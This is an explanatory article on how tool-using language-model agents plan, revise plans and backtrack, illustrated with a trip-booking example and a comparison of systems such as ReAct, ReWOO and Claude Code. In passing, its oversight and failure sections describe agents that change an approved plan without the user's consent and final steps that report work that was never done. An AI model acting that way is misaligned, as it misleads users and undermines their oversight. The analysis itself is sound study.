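# Open-loop and closed-loop tool use by language models: planning, step modification, plan revision and trace-back

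## Tool-using language models and four ways to control them

A language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to produce text. On its own, it can describe a train journey but not book one. Once a developer connects it to outside software, the text it writes can make that software search a database, edit a file or pay for a ticket. Each action returns a result, which is often unexpected. For example, the file may have moved or the ticket may have sold out. Depending on how the developer built it, the system may then continue with its original plan, change its next action, rewrite the rest of the plan, or go back to an earlier point and try another route. Researchers sort these designs into open-loop and closed-loop, two terms from control engineering.

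### The parts of an agent

A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A tool call is a request, such as a function name with arguments, that the model writes and outside software carries out. A controller outside the model has to parse a call such as `book_train(day="Tuesday")` and route it to the right tool, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

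The observation is what the tool returns, such as a price list, a web page, a confirmation number or an error message. *ToolChain* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a simulated house search, where the model called a function that did not exist and the software returned the error that an object "has no attribute 'set_min_baths'".

The environment is everything that the tool calls read or change, such as a website, a database or a simulator. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) treat it as a partially observable Markov decision process. This means that the environment has a true state, each action changes that state with some probability, and the agent receives observations instead of the state. These observations may not match the state, as when a hotel site still lists a room that another guest booked a minute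 ago.

An agent is a language model together with the program that runs its tool calls and returns the observations. Van Duijn and colleagues call this program the harness, and others call it a scaffold. It builds the text the model reads, tracks the task's state, and repeats the cycle of call and observation until the task ends. The harness adds each tool's output to that text, so earlier results can affect later actions. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its actions and observations in order.

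There are other definitions of "agent", and *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes that none is standard. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word only for systems that pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". Defining an agent by its parts doesn't specify the amount of oversight, which is useful when comparing systems with different amounts of it.

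### Open and closed loops

A heater on a timer runs from six to eight every morning, whatever the temperature of the house. If someone leaves a window open, the house stays cold, and on a mild day it gets too hot. This is open-loop control, because the timer receives no information about the temperature.

A thermostat is a closed-loop controller. It measures the temperature, compares it with the chosen setting, and keeps the heater on while the reading is too low, so the heater runs longer when a window is open. LibreTexts' *Introduction*, an engineering text, defines control as closed-loop when at least part of the information that changes the output comes from measuring the output itself. Very different agents can meet this definition, since only part of the information has to come from that measurement.

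FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback systems, gives robustness to uncertainty as a key benefit of feedback, but lists instability, sensor noise and added complexity as drawbacks. A timer avoids instability and sensor noise because it measures nothing. Both problems have rough counterparts in tool use. A thermostat in direct sunlight reads too high and leaves the house cold, and an agent that reads a wrong price will use it in its budget. An unstable controller keeps overcorrecting, and an agent can do something similar when it answers an error with a slightly different call that produces the same error. Zhuang and colleagues describe how one mistaken action can lead into "a faulty loop".

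A thermostat is only a partial analogy for an agent. It works from a single number, the gap between two temperatures, and has two possible actions. An agent receives a page of text, and the model has to work out whether anything on the page is a reason to act differently. Unlike a simple thermostat, an agent may also have a list of future actions, and it can sometimes undo what it has already done. "Closed-loop" is therefore too coarse a label for agents, and it helps to say which actions the feedback can change.

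### A trip with a budget of 300

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train and one night in a hotel early next week, to spend no more than 300, and then to email the itinerary to a colleague. The request includes some recent prices: 120 for the Tuesday train, 110 for the Wednesday train, and 140 for a hotel. From this the model can write a plan:

1. Check Tuesday room prices.
2. Book the Tuesday train for 120.
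3. Book the hotel at 140.
4. Email the itinerary.

The plan costs 260. Researchers use similar tasks to test agents. One of the test sets that Zhuang and colleagues used has 120 trip-booking requests and 20 functions that the model can call. A sample request is for train tickets from Des Moines to Cape Coral for three children and five adults.

The plan can fail in several ways, and three of them are worth keeping apart.

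- **Case A.** The hotel turns out to be full when the agent tries to book it. Another hotel has a room at 170.
- **Case B.** The price check shows that no Tuesday room costs less than 190. The agent has not yet booked the train.
- **Case C.** The price check still lists the room at 140, so the agent books the train. Only then does the hotel's reply show that the room has gone and that no other Tuesday room costs less than 190.

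### The four capabilities

Zhuang and colleagues compared tool-use methods in a table with a column for each of four capabilities: writing a complete plan, modifying the next step, modifying the plan, and tracing back. One notation covers all four. Write $g$ for the task, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, and $o_t$ for the observation that follows it. A plan is a sequence $(a_1, \dots, a_T)$, and in the trip $T = 4$. The history at step $t$ is

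$$h_t = (g, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

that is, the task plus everything that has happened before the agent chooses $a_t$. This is a slight idealisation. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and van Duijn and colleagues describe harnesses that replace older results with a summary.

**Open-loop planning** fixes the whole sequence from the task alone, and the agent carries it out unchanged:

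$$(a_1, \dots, a_T) \sim \rho(\cdot \mid g).$$

Here $\rho$ is the model acting as planner, and $\sim$ means that the model samples the plan from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different plans on different runs. The right-hand side contains no observations, so the results that tools return during the run don't affect what the agent does. In all three cases the agent therefore books the Tuesday train, sends a hotel booking that fails, and emails the colleague an itinerary with a room that nobody has reserved. In case B it does this even though its own price check has already revealed the problem.

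An agent is open-loop if it plans but has none of the other three capabilities. Most of the closed-loop methods in the table also have a tick for planning, so planning does not by itself make an agent open-loop.

**Step modification** chooses only the next action, and it uses the history to do so:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model when it chooses a single action. In case A the failed booking is now part of the history, so the model can pick the hotel at 170 as its next action. The trip costs 290. The model writes the email after that booking, so the email can name the right hotel.

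Zhuang and colleagues call this design greedy closed-loop. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) call it implicit closed-loop in *AdaPlanner* and define it a little more narrowly, as an agent that keeps its initial plan and changes one action at a time. Many agents of this type have no written plan. Under both definitions, the agent never rewrites the list of actions still to come.

Sun and colleagues object that an action can suit the latest result and still do harm later. In Case B, the next item on the plan after the price check is the Tuesday train, which costs 120 and is well within the budget. But an agent that books it has 180 left for a room that costs at least 190. The formula allows a model to think ahead, and a capable one may well foresee this problem and look at Wednesday instead. But the design does not require it to work out the rest of the trip before it pays for the train.

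**Plan revision** does require this. The agent rewrites all the actions from step $t$ onwards:

$$(a_t, \dots, a_{T'}) \sim \rho(\cdot \mid h_t, P_{t-1}),$$

where $P_{t-1}$ is the plan in force until then, and the new final step $T'$ may differ from the old one. In case B the revision happens at step 2. The new plan moves the trip to Wednesday, with the train at 110 and a room at 140, for a total of 250. The train, the hotel and the email all change together. Sun and colleagues call such systems explicit closed-loop, while Zhuang and colleagues simply call them closed-loop.

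Everything before step $t$ stays unchanged, which is a problem in case C because the agent has already paid for the Tuesday train. If it keeps that ticket and takes the room at 190, the trip costs 310. If it also buys a Wednesday train and leaves the Tuesday ticket unused, the total is 370.

**Trace-back** reopens an earlier choice. The agent returns to some step $k$ before the current step $t$ and continues along a different branch:

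$$(a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}, a'_k, a'_{k+1}, \dots), \qquad k < t, \quad a'_k \neq a_k.$$

In case C the agent goes back to step 2, the train booking. It cancels the Tuesday ticket for a fee of 30, then books the Wednesday train at 110 and the room at 140, for a total of 280. The agent needs to keep what it learned on the abandoned branch. If it restored the history as it stood at step 2, it would have no record of the price of 190 and could easily choose Tuesday again.

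The formula ignores whether the steps being undone have already been executed. An agent that is still comparing plans and has not run any tool call can go back by dropping some text. In case C, the agent has already paid for the Tuesday booking. Cancelling it is a new action with its own cost and chance of failure, and the booking stays in the trajectory. A plan-revising agent with a cancel function could write the same sequence of calls, so plan revision and trace-back are harder to tell apart in a real environment than in theory. Some actions have no cancel function, so once the colleague has read the email, the agent can only send a correction.

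### Reliability and human oversight

Two questions apply to each of the four capabilities. The first is how it affects reliability, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as consistently performing the intended function under the conditions for which the system was designed. In the trip example, the colleague must receive a true itinerary and the bill must stay within 300 over many runs, including runs where hotels are full. One good run is weak evidence of reliability, because the model samples its actions from a distribution and the environment also changes.

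The other question is how the capability affects a person's ability to foresee, check and stop the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists several tools of human oversight, including reviewing plans before execution, flagging irreversible actions, and redirecting an agent mid-task. How well these work depends partly on the agent's design. An open-loop agent lets the user read all four actions before any money is spent, but the plan won't show that the hotel is full. An agent that only modifies steps may have no plan to show, in which case the user can inspect little more than the next action.

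With plan revision, the user can read the plan, but it can change afterwards. Someone who approved a Tuesday trip has not approved a Wednesday one, even if Wednesday is cheaper and the original request allowed it. The meeting may be on Tuesday, and the user may have forgotten to say so. In case C the agent also pays a cancellation fee of 30 that was not in the first plan. The total stays within the budget, so a test that checks only the final bill and the itinerary would count the run as a success, even if nobody had a chance to object.

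## Classifying a given system

Few developers describe their product as open-loop or mention trace-back, so a reader usually has to work out which of the four capabilities a system has from its documentation and logs. Two papers from 2023 sorted the methods of their day this way. Their tables are a good starting point, although several entries fit badly.

### Two tables from 2023

Sun and colleagues sorted 13 methods by how they use feedback from the environment. Five ignore it (open-loop), six use it to choose the next action (implicit closed-loop), and two use it to revise the plan (explicit closed-loop). The last two are AdaPlanner, which Sun and colleagues introduced in the same paper, and DEPS, a planner for an open-world game.

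Yuchen Zhuang, joint first author of that paper, later led the ToolChain\* paper, whose table covers 22 methods and replaces the feedback column with the four capabilities. Most of the list seems to come from earlier work. Zhuang's doctoral dissertation, *Advancing Reasoning and Planning in Large Language Models via Reward Shaping* (2025), lists 17 of the same methods in an appendix on ToolQA, a 2023 test set for answering questions with tools. Five of them have "feedback" or "human feedback" in the column for how each method reasons. Those five form the greedy closed-loop group in the ToolChain\* table, and the other twelve form its open-loop group.

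Here are eight rows of the ToolChain\* table. The last column adds the label from Sun and colleagues, where they gave one.

| Method | What it does | Planning | Step modification | Plan revision | Trace-back | Three-class label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought | Writes out reasoning before an answer | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | Open-loop |
| Toolformer | Inserts tool calls into text as it writes | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – |
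| HuggingGPT | Plans a series of calls to other AI models | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | Open-loop |
| WebGPT | Browses the web to answer questions | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | – |
| ReAct | Alternates written reasoning with tool calls | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | Implicit closed-loop |
| DEPS | Plans for an open-world game | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | Explicit closed-loop |
| Tree-of-Thoughts | Searches over lines of reasoning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
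| ToolChain\* | Searches over sequences of tool calls | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |

AdaPlanner is in the same group as DEPS and also has a cross for trace-back. The two tables share six methods and agree on all six. This agreement is weak support for the scheme, because some of the same people worked on both tables.

In their table, Sun and colleagues recorded whether a method uses feedback to change an action or a plan. Zhuang and colleagues recorded only whether it makes the change, and their column definitions don't mention feedback, so a method can get a tick in their table for step modification or plan revision without running any tools.

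### Four questions for documentation and logs

The following questions cover the same four capabilities, but the second and third require feedback from a tool.

1. Before the first tool call runs, does the system write out the whole sequence of actions? This is planning. The sequence may be a numbered list or a short program. A remark such as "first I'll check the prices" covers only one action, so it doesn't count.
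2. Can the model choose a different next action because of what a tool returned? This is step modification. In a log, find a call that failed and see whether the next call responds to the failure.
3. Can the model rewrite the list of remaining actions because of what a tool returned? This is plan revision. The log should contain a second plan, written after an observation, that changes more than the next action.
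4. Can the system return to an earlier action and continue from there along a different branch? This is trace-back. Look for an abandoned attempt and a new one from the same starting point.

To classify a system from its logs, the reader needs runs in which a tool returned an error or an unexpected result. Logs from other runs are of little use because different designs can behave identically. In the trip example, if the hotel has a room at 140, all four designs can produce the same four calls in the same order. Even a log that includes an error shows only what the system did in that run, and the system may have capabilities it didn't need to use.

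A fixed plan is a borderline case for the second question if a step such as "email the confirmation number from step 3" has a blank that the program fills in during the run. The text of the email then depends on an observation, but the answer is still no because the model hasn't chosen a different action. AdaPlanner is a closer case. Its plans can include a step where the model reads an observation and picks out a detail for later actions, such as which lettuce it has found. Sun and colleagues count this as using feedback, which seems fair because the model has to interpret the text.

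### Entries that fit badly

Zhuang and colleagues give ReAct a tick for planning, which they define as generating a complete plan, but ReAct chooses one action at a time. *A Review of Prominent Paradigms for LLM-Based Agents* (Li, 2024) separates actors, which go from a state to a single action, from planners, which produce a sequence, and lists ReAct as an actor. Sun and colleagues are inconsistent. Their table puts ReAct under a heading that includes "with Fixed Plan", while their abstract describes existing methods that act "greedily without planning". The tick makes sense only if planning includes the reasoning that ReAct writes before each call. For ReAct as a method, the answer to the first question is no, though a particular run may contain a full plan because the model can write one in its reasoning.

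Toolformer has the same tick, and it doesn't write a list of calls in advance either. It learned when to call tools from training text with calls inserted into it (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*), and it makes its calls in the middle of the text it is writing. In Li's general description of this kind of tool use, a program watches the tokens as they appear, pauses the model when it detects a call, runs the tool, and adds the output to the text before the model continues. The result can therefore affect the rest of the answer, which is a form of feedback, but not necessarily a later tool call. Zhuang and colleagues record one tool per problem for Toolformer and for eight of the other open-loop methods. If a system makes only one call, it has no remaining actions to revise, so the label "open-loop" is not very informative.

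Reflexion is an agent that writes a critique of a failed attempt and uses it in the next one. Sun and colleagues list it as implicit closed-loop, which describes its behavior within an attempt. Between attempts it restarts the whole task, which their table records only as "Past Failure" in a separate column. In the notation for trace-back, a restart is a return to step $k = 1$. Restarting works well if the developer can reset the environment, but in case C of the trip, the second attempt would begin with the Tuesday train already paid for.

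AdaPlanner is difficult to classify because it has a cross for trace-back, yet Sun and colleagues describe it as resuming from an intermediate checkpoint. The cross is defensible because resuming leaves the environment as the earlier actions left it. AdaPlanner writes its plan as a program, and the checkpoint holds that program's variables.

The most important misfit is ToolChain\* itself, which has all four ticks. It compares possible sequences of calls by an estimated cost with four terms:

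- how closely the sequence resembles successful plans in a memory
- how often the model proposes the action when it samples several times
- where similar actions come in the stored plans
- how far along the action is in a plan that the model imagines to the end

None of these terms contains an observation from the current task. The memory grows as plans succeed, so results from earlier tasks have some influence. But in the paper's formal description, the tools run only after the search has produced a whole plan.

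In case B, such a search could go back and forth between Tuesday and Wednesday many times, but it wouldn't find that every Tuesday room costs at least 190, because the price check hasn't run. By the definition of open-loop planning, ToolChain\* is an open-loop system with an unusually careful planner. This is awkward for Zhuang and colleagues, who criticise closed-loop methods for having no way to go back over "already executed plans", because their own search goes back over plans that haven't been executed.

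### Where feedback comes from and where the return happens

A classification should therefore also record whether the feedback comes from the model's own judgement, a simulation or the live environment. Li describes separate roles for a model that scores actions or plans (an evaluator) and a model that predicts how the environment will change (a dynamic model). An evaluator can detect that a plan costs more than 300, but not that the hotel is full.

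A simulation may or may not contain that information. In their 2026 survey of environments, Li and colleagues distinguish simulators that run on explicit code from those in which a neural network predicts the next state. In WebDreamer, for example, a language model predicts how a website will respond to an action. If the same model writes the plan and the prediction, it can make the same mistake in both. Feedback can also come from a person, so a log should record whether a tool result or a user's comment led to the change.

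The other fact to record is where the agent goes back.

| Place of the return | What going back takes | What the agent can learn first |
|---|---|---|
| In thought | Dropping a branch that the agent hasn't executed | What the model can work out from the information it has |
| In a resettable copy | Restoring the copy to a saved state | How the copy responds, which may differ from the real site |
| In the live environment | Restoring a saved state where one exists, or taking a new action, such as cancelling the train for a fee of 30 | How the real site responds |

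Tree-of-Thoughts belongs in the first row. Li notes that such methods use the model's proposed actions to extend a search tree instead of executing them.

The source of the feedback doesn't determine whether the agent goes back in thought or in the live environment. In case B, the agent gets the price of 190 from the live site but hasn't booked anything yet, so it can reconsider the day in thought. In case C, it gets the same information from the same source but has to go back in the live environment.

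### Open-loop tests

Recent surveys divide the field differently. Hu and colleagues sort methods that rely on prompting alone into three groups: those that alternate reasoning with action, those that separate planning from execution, and those that reason by writing programs. ReAct and Reflexion are both in the first group, so this grouping doesn't depend on whether a system restarts.

Li and colleagues use only two classes, open-loop and closed-loop, and don't distinguish systems by which actions the feedback can change. HuggingGPT is still open-loop under this scheme. ReAct and AdaPlanner would both count as closed-loop, although only AdaPlanner revises its plan.

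They also treat the split as an attribute of environments, which is odd for a distinction about what an agent does with its observations, but useful for judging tests. TaskBench asks a model to produce a graph of tool calls from the user's instruction and never gives it feedback from running them, so every agent is open-loop on that test, whatever it can do elsewhere. Mind2Web uses saved snapshots of websites and compares each predicted action with a human's, so the agent never sees the results of its own actions. Zhuang and colleagues left ReAct and AdaPlanner out of a comparison on school maths problems because the problems provide no feedback from an environment. A low score can indicate a weakness in closed-loop control only if the test gave the agent something to react to.

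### Classifying Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* has enough detail to answer most of the questions.

Planning is optional. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. The model can read those files before it proposes the plan, so the plan may already depend on observations as well as on the task. The descriptions of the other modes don't list a complete plan as a required step.

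The system clearly performs step modification. Anthropic describes a loop in which the model uses what it learned in one step to decide what the next step requires. To fix failing tests, for example, it might run them, read the errors, edit the code and run the tests again. The feedback comes from real files and test results, and from the user, who can type a correction that the model reads before its next step.

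Plan revision is harder to judge. Anthropic says the model breaks complex tasks into steps and adjusts as it learns, which could mean changing the next step or the whole list. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result in a plain text file, so a reader can search the file for a second plan to check whether the model revised its plan in a given run.

Claude Code also has a form of trace-back, but the user usually starts it. Anthropic's guide to checkpoints describes a menu where the user picks an earlier prompt and restores the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* lists trying a different approach as one use of restoring files. Restoring only the files is the closest match to trace-back in the trip example, because the conversation still contains what the model learned on the abandoned branch. The menu returns to prompts, not to individual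 tool calls, so it can't go back to the third of twenty edits that followed one prompt.

Returning to a checkpoint changes the user's real files, unless the user has set up a separate working copy of the project. Anthropic warns that checkpoints miss file changes made by shell commands and most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Checkpoints also don't cover databases, outside services or deployments. For those, users have to rely on permission settings, which can block a call before it runs.

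## Planning every step before acting

An agent that plans everything in advance has to refer to results it doesn't have yet. In the trip example, the email should contain two booking numbers that don't exist when the model writes the plan. Several systems from 2023 used placeholders for such results. Newer ones have the model write a short program that uses variables instead.

### From a request to a dependency graph

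The procedure is much the same in all of these systems:

1. The model splits the task into tool calls.
2. It marks which earlier results each call needs.
3. Where an argument is still unknown, it writes a placeholder, such as `$1` for the result of call 1.
4. A program runs the calls. It holds each call back until the results it needs have arrived, and then puts them in place of the placeholders.
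5. The model composes an answer from the results.

For the trip, the plan could look like this:

```
$1 = check_rooms(day="Tuesday")
$2 = book_train(day="Tuesday")
$3 = book_hotel(room=$1, price=140)
$4 = send_email(train=$2, hotel=$3)
```

The placeholders define a dependency graph, in which an arrow means that one call needs the result of another:

```
$1 check_rooms ───► $3 book_hotel ───┐
                                     ├───► $4 send_email
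$2 book_train ───────────────────────┘
```

The graph has no arrow from the price check to the train booking because the booking doesn't use the price. A program that starts every call as early as possible will therefore run both at once. This saves time, but the agent pays for the train before it learns the price of a room, which turns case B (no affordable room, train not yet booked) into case C (no affordable room, train already paid for). The graph shows which values a call needs, but not whether the call is still a good idea. A developer can add an arrow to make the train booking wait, but waiting only helps if something then uses the price to decide whether to book.

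### Four systems from 2023

In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to plan calls to AI models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Each entry in the plan has a task name, an identifier, a list of the tasks it depends on, and its arguments. For example, if a user asks for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose as a person in a photograph, the plan starts with pose detection, and the entry for drawing the picture has a placeholder where the pose will go. ChatGPT also picks a model for each task and writes the final reply.

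Models of the time often got the plan wrong. Shen and colleagues asked experts to write plans for 46 complex requests and compared GPT-4's plans with them. GPT-4 was right on 41% of the requests that needed a simple sequence and 58% of those that needed a graph, even though the comparison covered only the types of task, not their arguments.

In Lu, Peng and colleagues' *Chameleon* (2023), the plan is a list of module names, such as "text detector" followed by "knowledge retrieval". It needs no placeholders, because every module reads a shared store of earlier results and adds its own. If the list breaks certain rules about order, the system uses a default sequence instead. With GPT-4 as the planner, Chameleon scored 86.5% on a set of school science questions, only 2.5 points more than GPT-4 scored by reasoning step by step without these tools. On maths problems that include tables, it scored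 98.8%, only 1.9 points more than GPT-4 scored by writing a program.

ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", has three parts. A planner writes all the steps, with placeholders for evidence that will arrive later. A worker then runs the tools, and a solver uses the plan and the evidence to write the answer. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with ReAct, which chooses one call at a time, on six public test sets. On average, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher. ReAct used more tokens mainly because it sends its instructions and growing history to the model again before every call.

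The gain in accuracy is surprising, since ReWOO has less information when it chooses its calls. To explain it, Xu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs of each system on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several articles. They found bad reasoning in 76 of the ReAct runs and 51 of the ReWOO runs. Eighteen ReAct runs also reached the model's limit of 4,096 tokens, while no ReWOO run did. These runs typically tried one tool, then another, then went back to the first until they ran out of space. Much of ReWOO's advantage seems to come from avoiding these loops, which are a weakness of an older model with little room for text. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents generally do better without seeing results.

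LLMCompiler adds parallel execution. Ordinary compilers translate programs into machine instructions and look for instructions that can run at the same time. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to tool calls. When asked how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's, the system looks up both values in parallel and then does the calculation. The table compares LLMCompiler with ReAct, using OpenAI's models.

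| Test | Pattern of calls | Speed | Cost | Accuracy, ReAct | Accuracy, LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Two independent searches | 1.8 times faster | 3.4 times cheaper | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| Movie recommendation | Eight independent searches | 3.7 times faster | 6.7 times cheaper | 72.5% | 77.1% |
| ParallelQA | Searches, then arithmetic | 2.2 times faster | 4.7 times cheaper | 89.1% | 89.4% |

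The savings are large on all three tests, but accuracy clearly improves on only one. Kim and colleagues also report a gain of about nine points on ParallelQA with a weaker model, LLaMA-2 70B. ReAct repeated calls in about a fifth of those examples, so part of this gain comes from avoiding loops.

LLMCompiler can start a call as soon as the planner has written it, before the rest of the plan is finished. This made it up to 1.3 times faster, but a user can't read the complete plan before the first call runs. LLMCompiler can also write a new graph when the results require one, though the tests in the table didn't require this.

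### Programs that call tools

A list of calls with placeholders is close to a computer program. In the newer design, the model writes an actual program, which makes many tool calls without running the model between them.

In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, Claude writes a Python script in which each tool is a function, and the script runs in an isolated container. When the script reaches a tool call, it pauses while the developer's software runs the tool, then continues with the result. Claude sees only what the script prints at the end. To check whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets, an agent that calls tools one by one needs 20 round trips to the model and must read thousands of expense items. A script can do all 20 lookups and print only the names of the employees who overspent.

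The measured effect depends on the task:

- On a project-management test with 75 tools, Claude used about 38% fewer billed input tokens, with no change in accuracy.
- On two tests of web research, performance improved by 11% on average, with 24% fewer input tokens.
- On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%.

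On τ²-bench the agent makes only one or two calls per turn, one after the other, so a script saves little and still has to be written. Anthropic advises against scripts when the model has to think about each result before choosing the next call. As a rule of thumb, a script suits a task if no result could change which calls are needed. It therefore suits the budget check, where the agent has to look up all 20 employees whatever it finds, better than the trip, where the price of a room can change the day of the train.

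Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, calls its version Code Mode. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. In September 2025, Varda and Pai reported in *Code Mode* that agents could handle more tools, and more complex ones, when the model wrote code to call them. They suggest this may be because models have seen a lot of real code in training but only a few artificial examples of tool calls. In a later post with the same main title, Carey describes the code as "a compact plan".

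Code Mode also shortens the tool descriptions that a model has to read. The model writes code to search for the operations it needs and then to run them. According to Tomé and Curry's *Code Mode*, a video with demonstrations, access to more than 2,500 Cloudflare operations takes about 1,000 tokens. Anthropic's tests are better evidence of reliability, because the token count doesn't measure whether the model succeeds at tasks. Code Mode is now the default in one of Cloudflare's products, according to the company's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

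Systems in which the model writes scripts are open-loop only while a script is running. Once the script ends, the model reads the output and can write another script, so a long task becomes a series of short open-loop stretches.

### Foreseen and unforeseen events

Unlike a plain list, a program can contain branches. Here is a script for the trip that checks the budget before it buys anything:

```python
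room = check_rooms("Tuesday")
if room.price + 120 <= 300:
    day = "Tuesday"
else:
    day = "Wednesday"
train = book_train(day)
hotel = book_hotel(day)
send_email(train, hotel)
```

In case B, Tuesday turns out to be over budget, so the script moves the trip to Wednesday. The model wrote this rule before any tool ran and plays no part in applying it. Like a thermostat, the script has a fixed response to a reading that its designer expected. A control engineer could still fairly call this closed-loop, because a measurement changes what the script does.

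The script fails in Case C because it has no line to handle the hotel being full after it has bought the train ticket. If the booking function raises an error, the script stops with the ticket already bought. If the function instead returns the failure message as ordinary text, the script continues and puts that message in the email.

A script can only test for conditions that the model thought of when it wrote the code. The model could have added a branch for a full hotel, but that branch might not cover a hotel that offers a place on a waiting list, or holds the room for an hour until someone phones to confirm. A model that reads such a reply can usually work out what it means, even if it has never considered the possibility before. Covering many conditions in a script is also laborious. If each of the four calls has three outcomes that matter, the run can go 3⁴ = 81 different ways. Kim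 and colleagues similarly suggest fixing simple if-else choices in advance and writing a new plan for more complex ones.

Loops help when the agent knows what kind of object it needs but not where to find it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a simulated room with a dozen shelves, several drawers and cabinets, and an instruction to put a vase in the safe. ReWOO's planner doesn't know where the vase is, so its list has to cover every place that might hold one. A program needs only a few lines to check each place in turn and stop when it finds a vase. If the vase is in a locked cabinet, though, the loop may skip that cabinet and report that there is no vase.

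A script can also have a general rule to stop at any error and return control to the model. This is sensible, but it doesn't catch unexpected results that look normal. Fixing the plan in advance also has a security advantage, because a malicious web page can't add new calls to it.

### How errors multiply

Suppose that a plan has $n$ steps, all of them are necessary, and nothing corrects a step that fails. Write $S_i$ for the event that step $i$ succeeds. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is

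$$P(S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_n) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1) \cdots P(S_n \mid S_1, \dots, S_{n-1}).$$

If the steps are independent, each factor is $P(S_i)$. If every step also has the same probability $p$ of success, the product is $p^n$. With $p = 0.95$ and ten steps, this is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

| Success rate per step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
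| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

For a ten-step plan to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Running steps in parallel doesn't make success more likely, because $n$ counts every necessary call, not just those on the longest path through the graph. The trip still has four necessary calls if the first two run in parallel.

Human judges reviewed HuggingGPT's work on 130 requests, with GPT-3.5 as the planner. They found 78% of the plans and 84% of the model choices reasonable, and the system resolved 63% of the requests. That is close to the product of the first two rates, 66%, but the match may be partly luck, since running the chosen models could add further failures.

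In practice, steps are often not independent, sometimes because their failures share a cause. Suppose a plan makes ten calls to a booking site that is down 5% of the time and otherwise works perfectly. Each call succeeds 95% of the time, but the calls all succeed or fail together, so the whole plan also succeeds 95% of the time. At the other extreme, if each of the ten steps fails in a different 5% of runs, half of all runs contain a failure and the plan succeeds only 50% of the time. A 95% success rate per step is therefore compatible with anything from 50% to 95% for the whole plan, and the 60% figure holds only if the steps are independent. A developer has to measure complete runs to find out where a real system falls in that range.

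Misreading the request can also cause several steps to fail together. If the model takes "early next week" to mean the wrong week, the price check, the train and the hotel will all be wrong. Repeating the same plan might fix a brief network fault, but it won't fix this.

The other assumption, that every step is necessary, can make $p^n$ too low. Chameleon with ChatGPT as its planner used the knowledge retrieval module on 72% of the science questions, but when Lu and colleagues disabled the module, accuracy on a sample of 500 fell by only 7.8 points. The model could often answer from what it had learned in training. A later step can make up for a missing fact, but not for a missing action such as booking a hotel.

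### How failure shows

**Invented arguments.** A planner has to write arguments before it has seen any data. If it doesn't use a placeholder, it may invent a plausible value, such as an identification number that no hotel has. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists wrongly assigned arguments and invalid assumptions among the common errors of agents that use many tools. Planners can also choose the wrong tool. In the ReWOO experiments, the planner did worse with seven tools than with two. Of 20 questions that it got right with two tools and wrong with seven, 17 involved a misused tool, such as a search for a celebrity on Yelp, a review site for local businesses.

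**Steps built on an empty result.** One ReWOO plan searched Wikipedia for a person and then asked a language model to extract the person's age from the result. The page didn't give an age, but the next step ran anyway. Programs can fail in the same way. One of Anthropic's sample scripts fetches a server's log, counts the lines that contain "ERROR" in capitals, and prints the total. Elsewhere on the same page, an example of a failed tool call returns a message beginning "Error: Query timeout". If the log tool returned that message as text, the script would find no "ERROR" and print "Found 0 errors". The script saves tokens by keeping the raw result to itself, so the model would see only this line and lose a chance to notice the mistake.

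The final step has to produce an answer whether or not the earlier ones worked, so it can confidently report work that wasn't done. Xu and colleagues tested this by making every tool return "No evidence found" on HotpotQA. ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. They take this as a sign that ReWOO is more robust, but its correct answers can't have come from the tools, so the solver must have relied on the model's own knowledge or guessed. The same model scored 37.8% when it answered directly, without tools.

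A lucky guess can still earn credit on a quiz question, but if the model guesses details of the trip, it could send the colleague a false itinerary. A developer can reduce this risk by having the program rather than the model fill in the booking numbers from the tools' outputs, and by blocking the email if any number is missing.

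## Choosing each action after the last result

An agent that waits for each result before it chooses its next call doesn't need placeholders. By the time it writes the email in the trip example, both booking numbers are in its history. The best-known design of this kind is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which repeats a simple loop:

1. Reason: the model writes a short thought about the task and the latest result.
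2. Act: the model writes one tool call.
3. Observe: the harness runs the call and adds the result to the history.
4. Repeat: the model reads the longer history and starts again, until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.

If $z_t$ is the thought at step $t$, one round of the loop is

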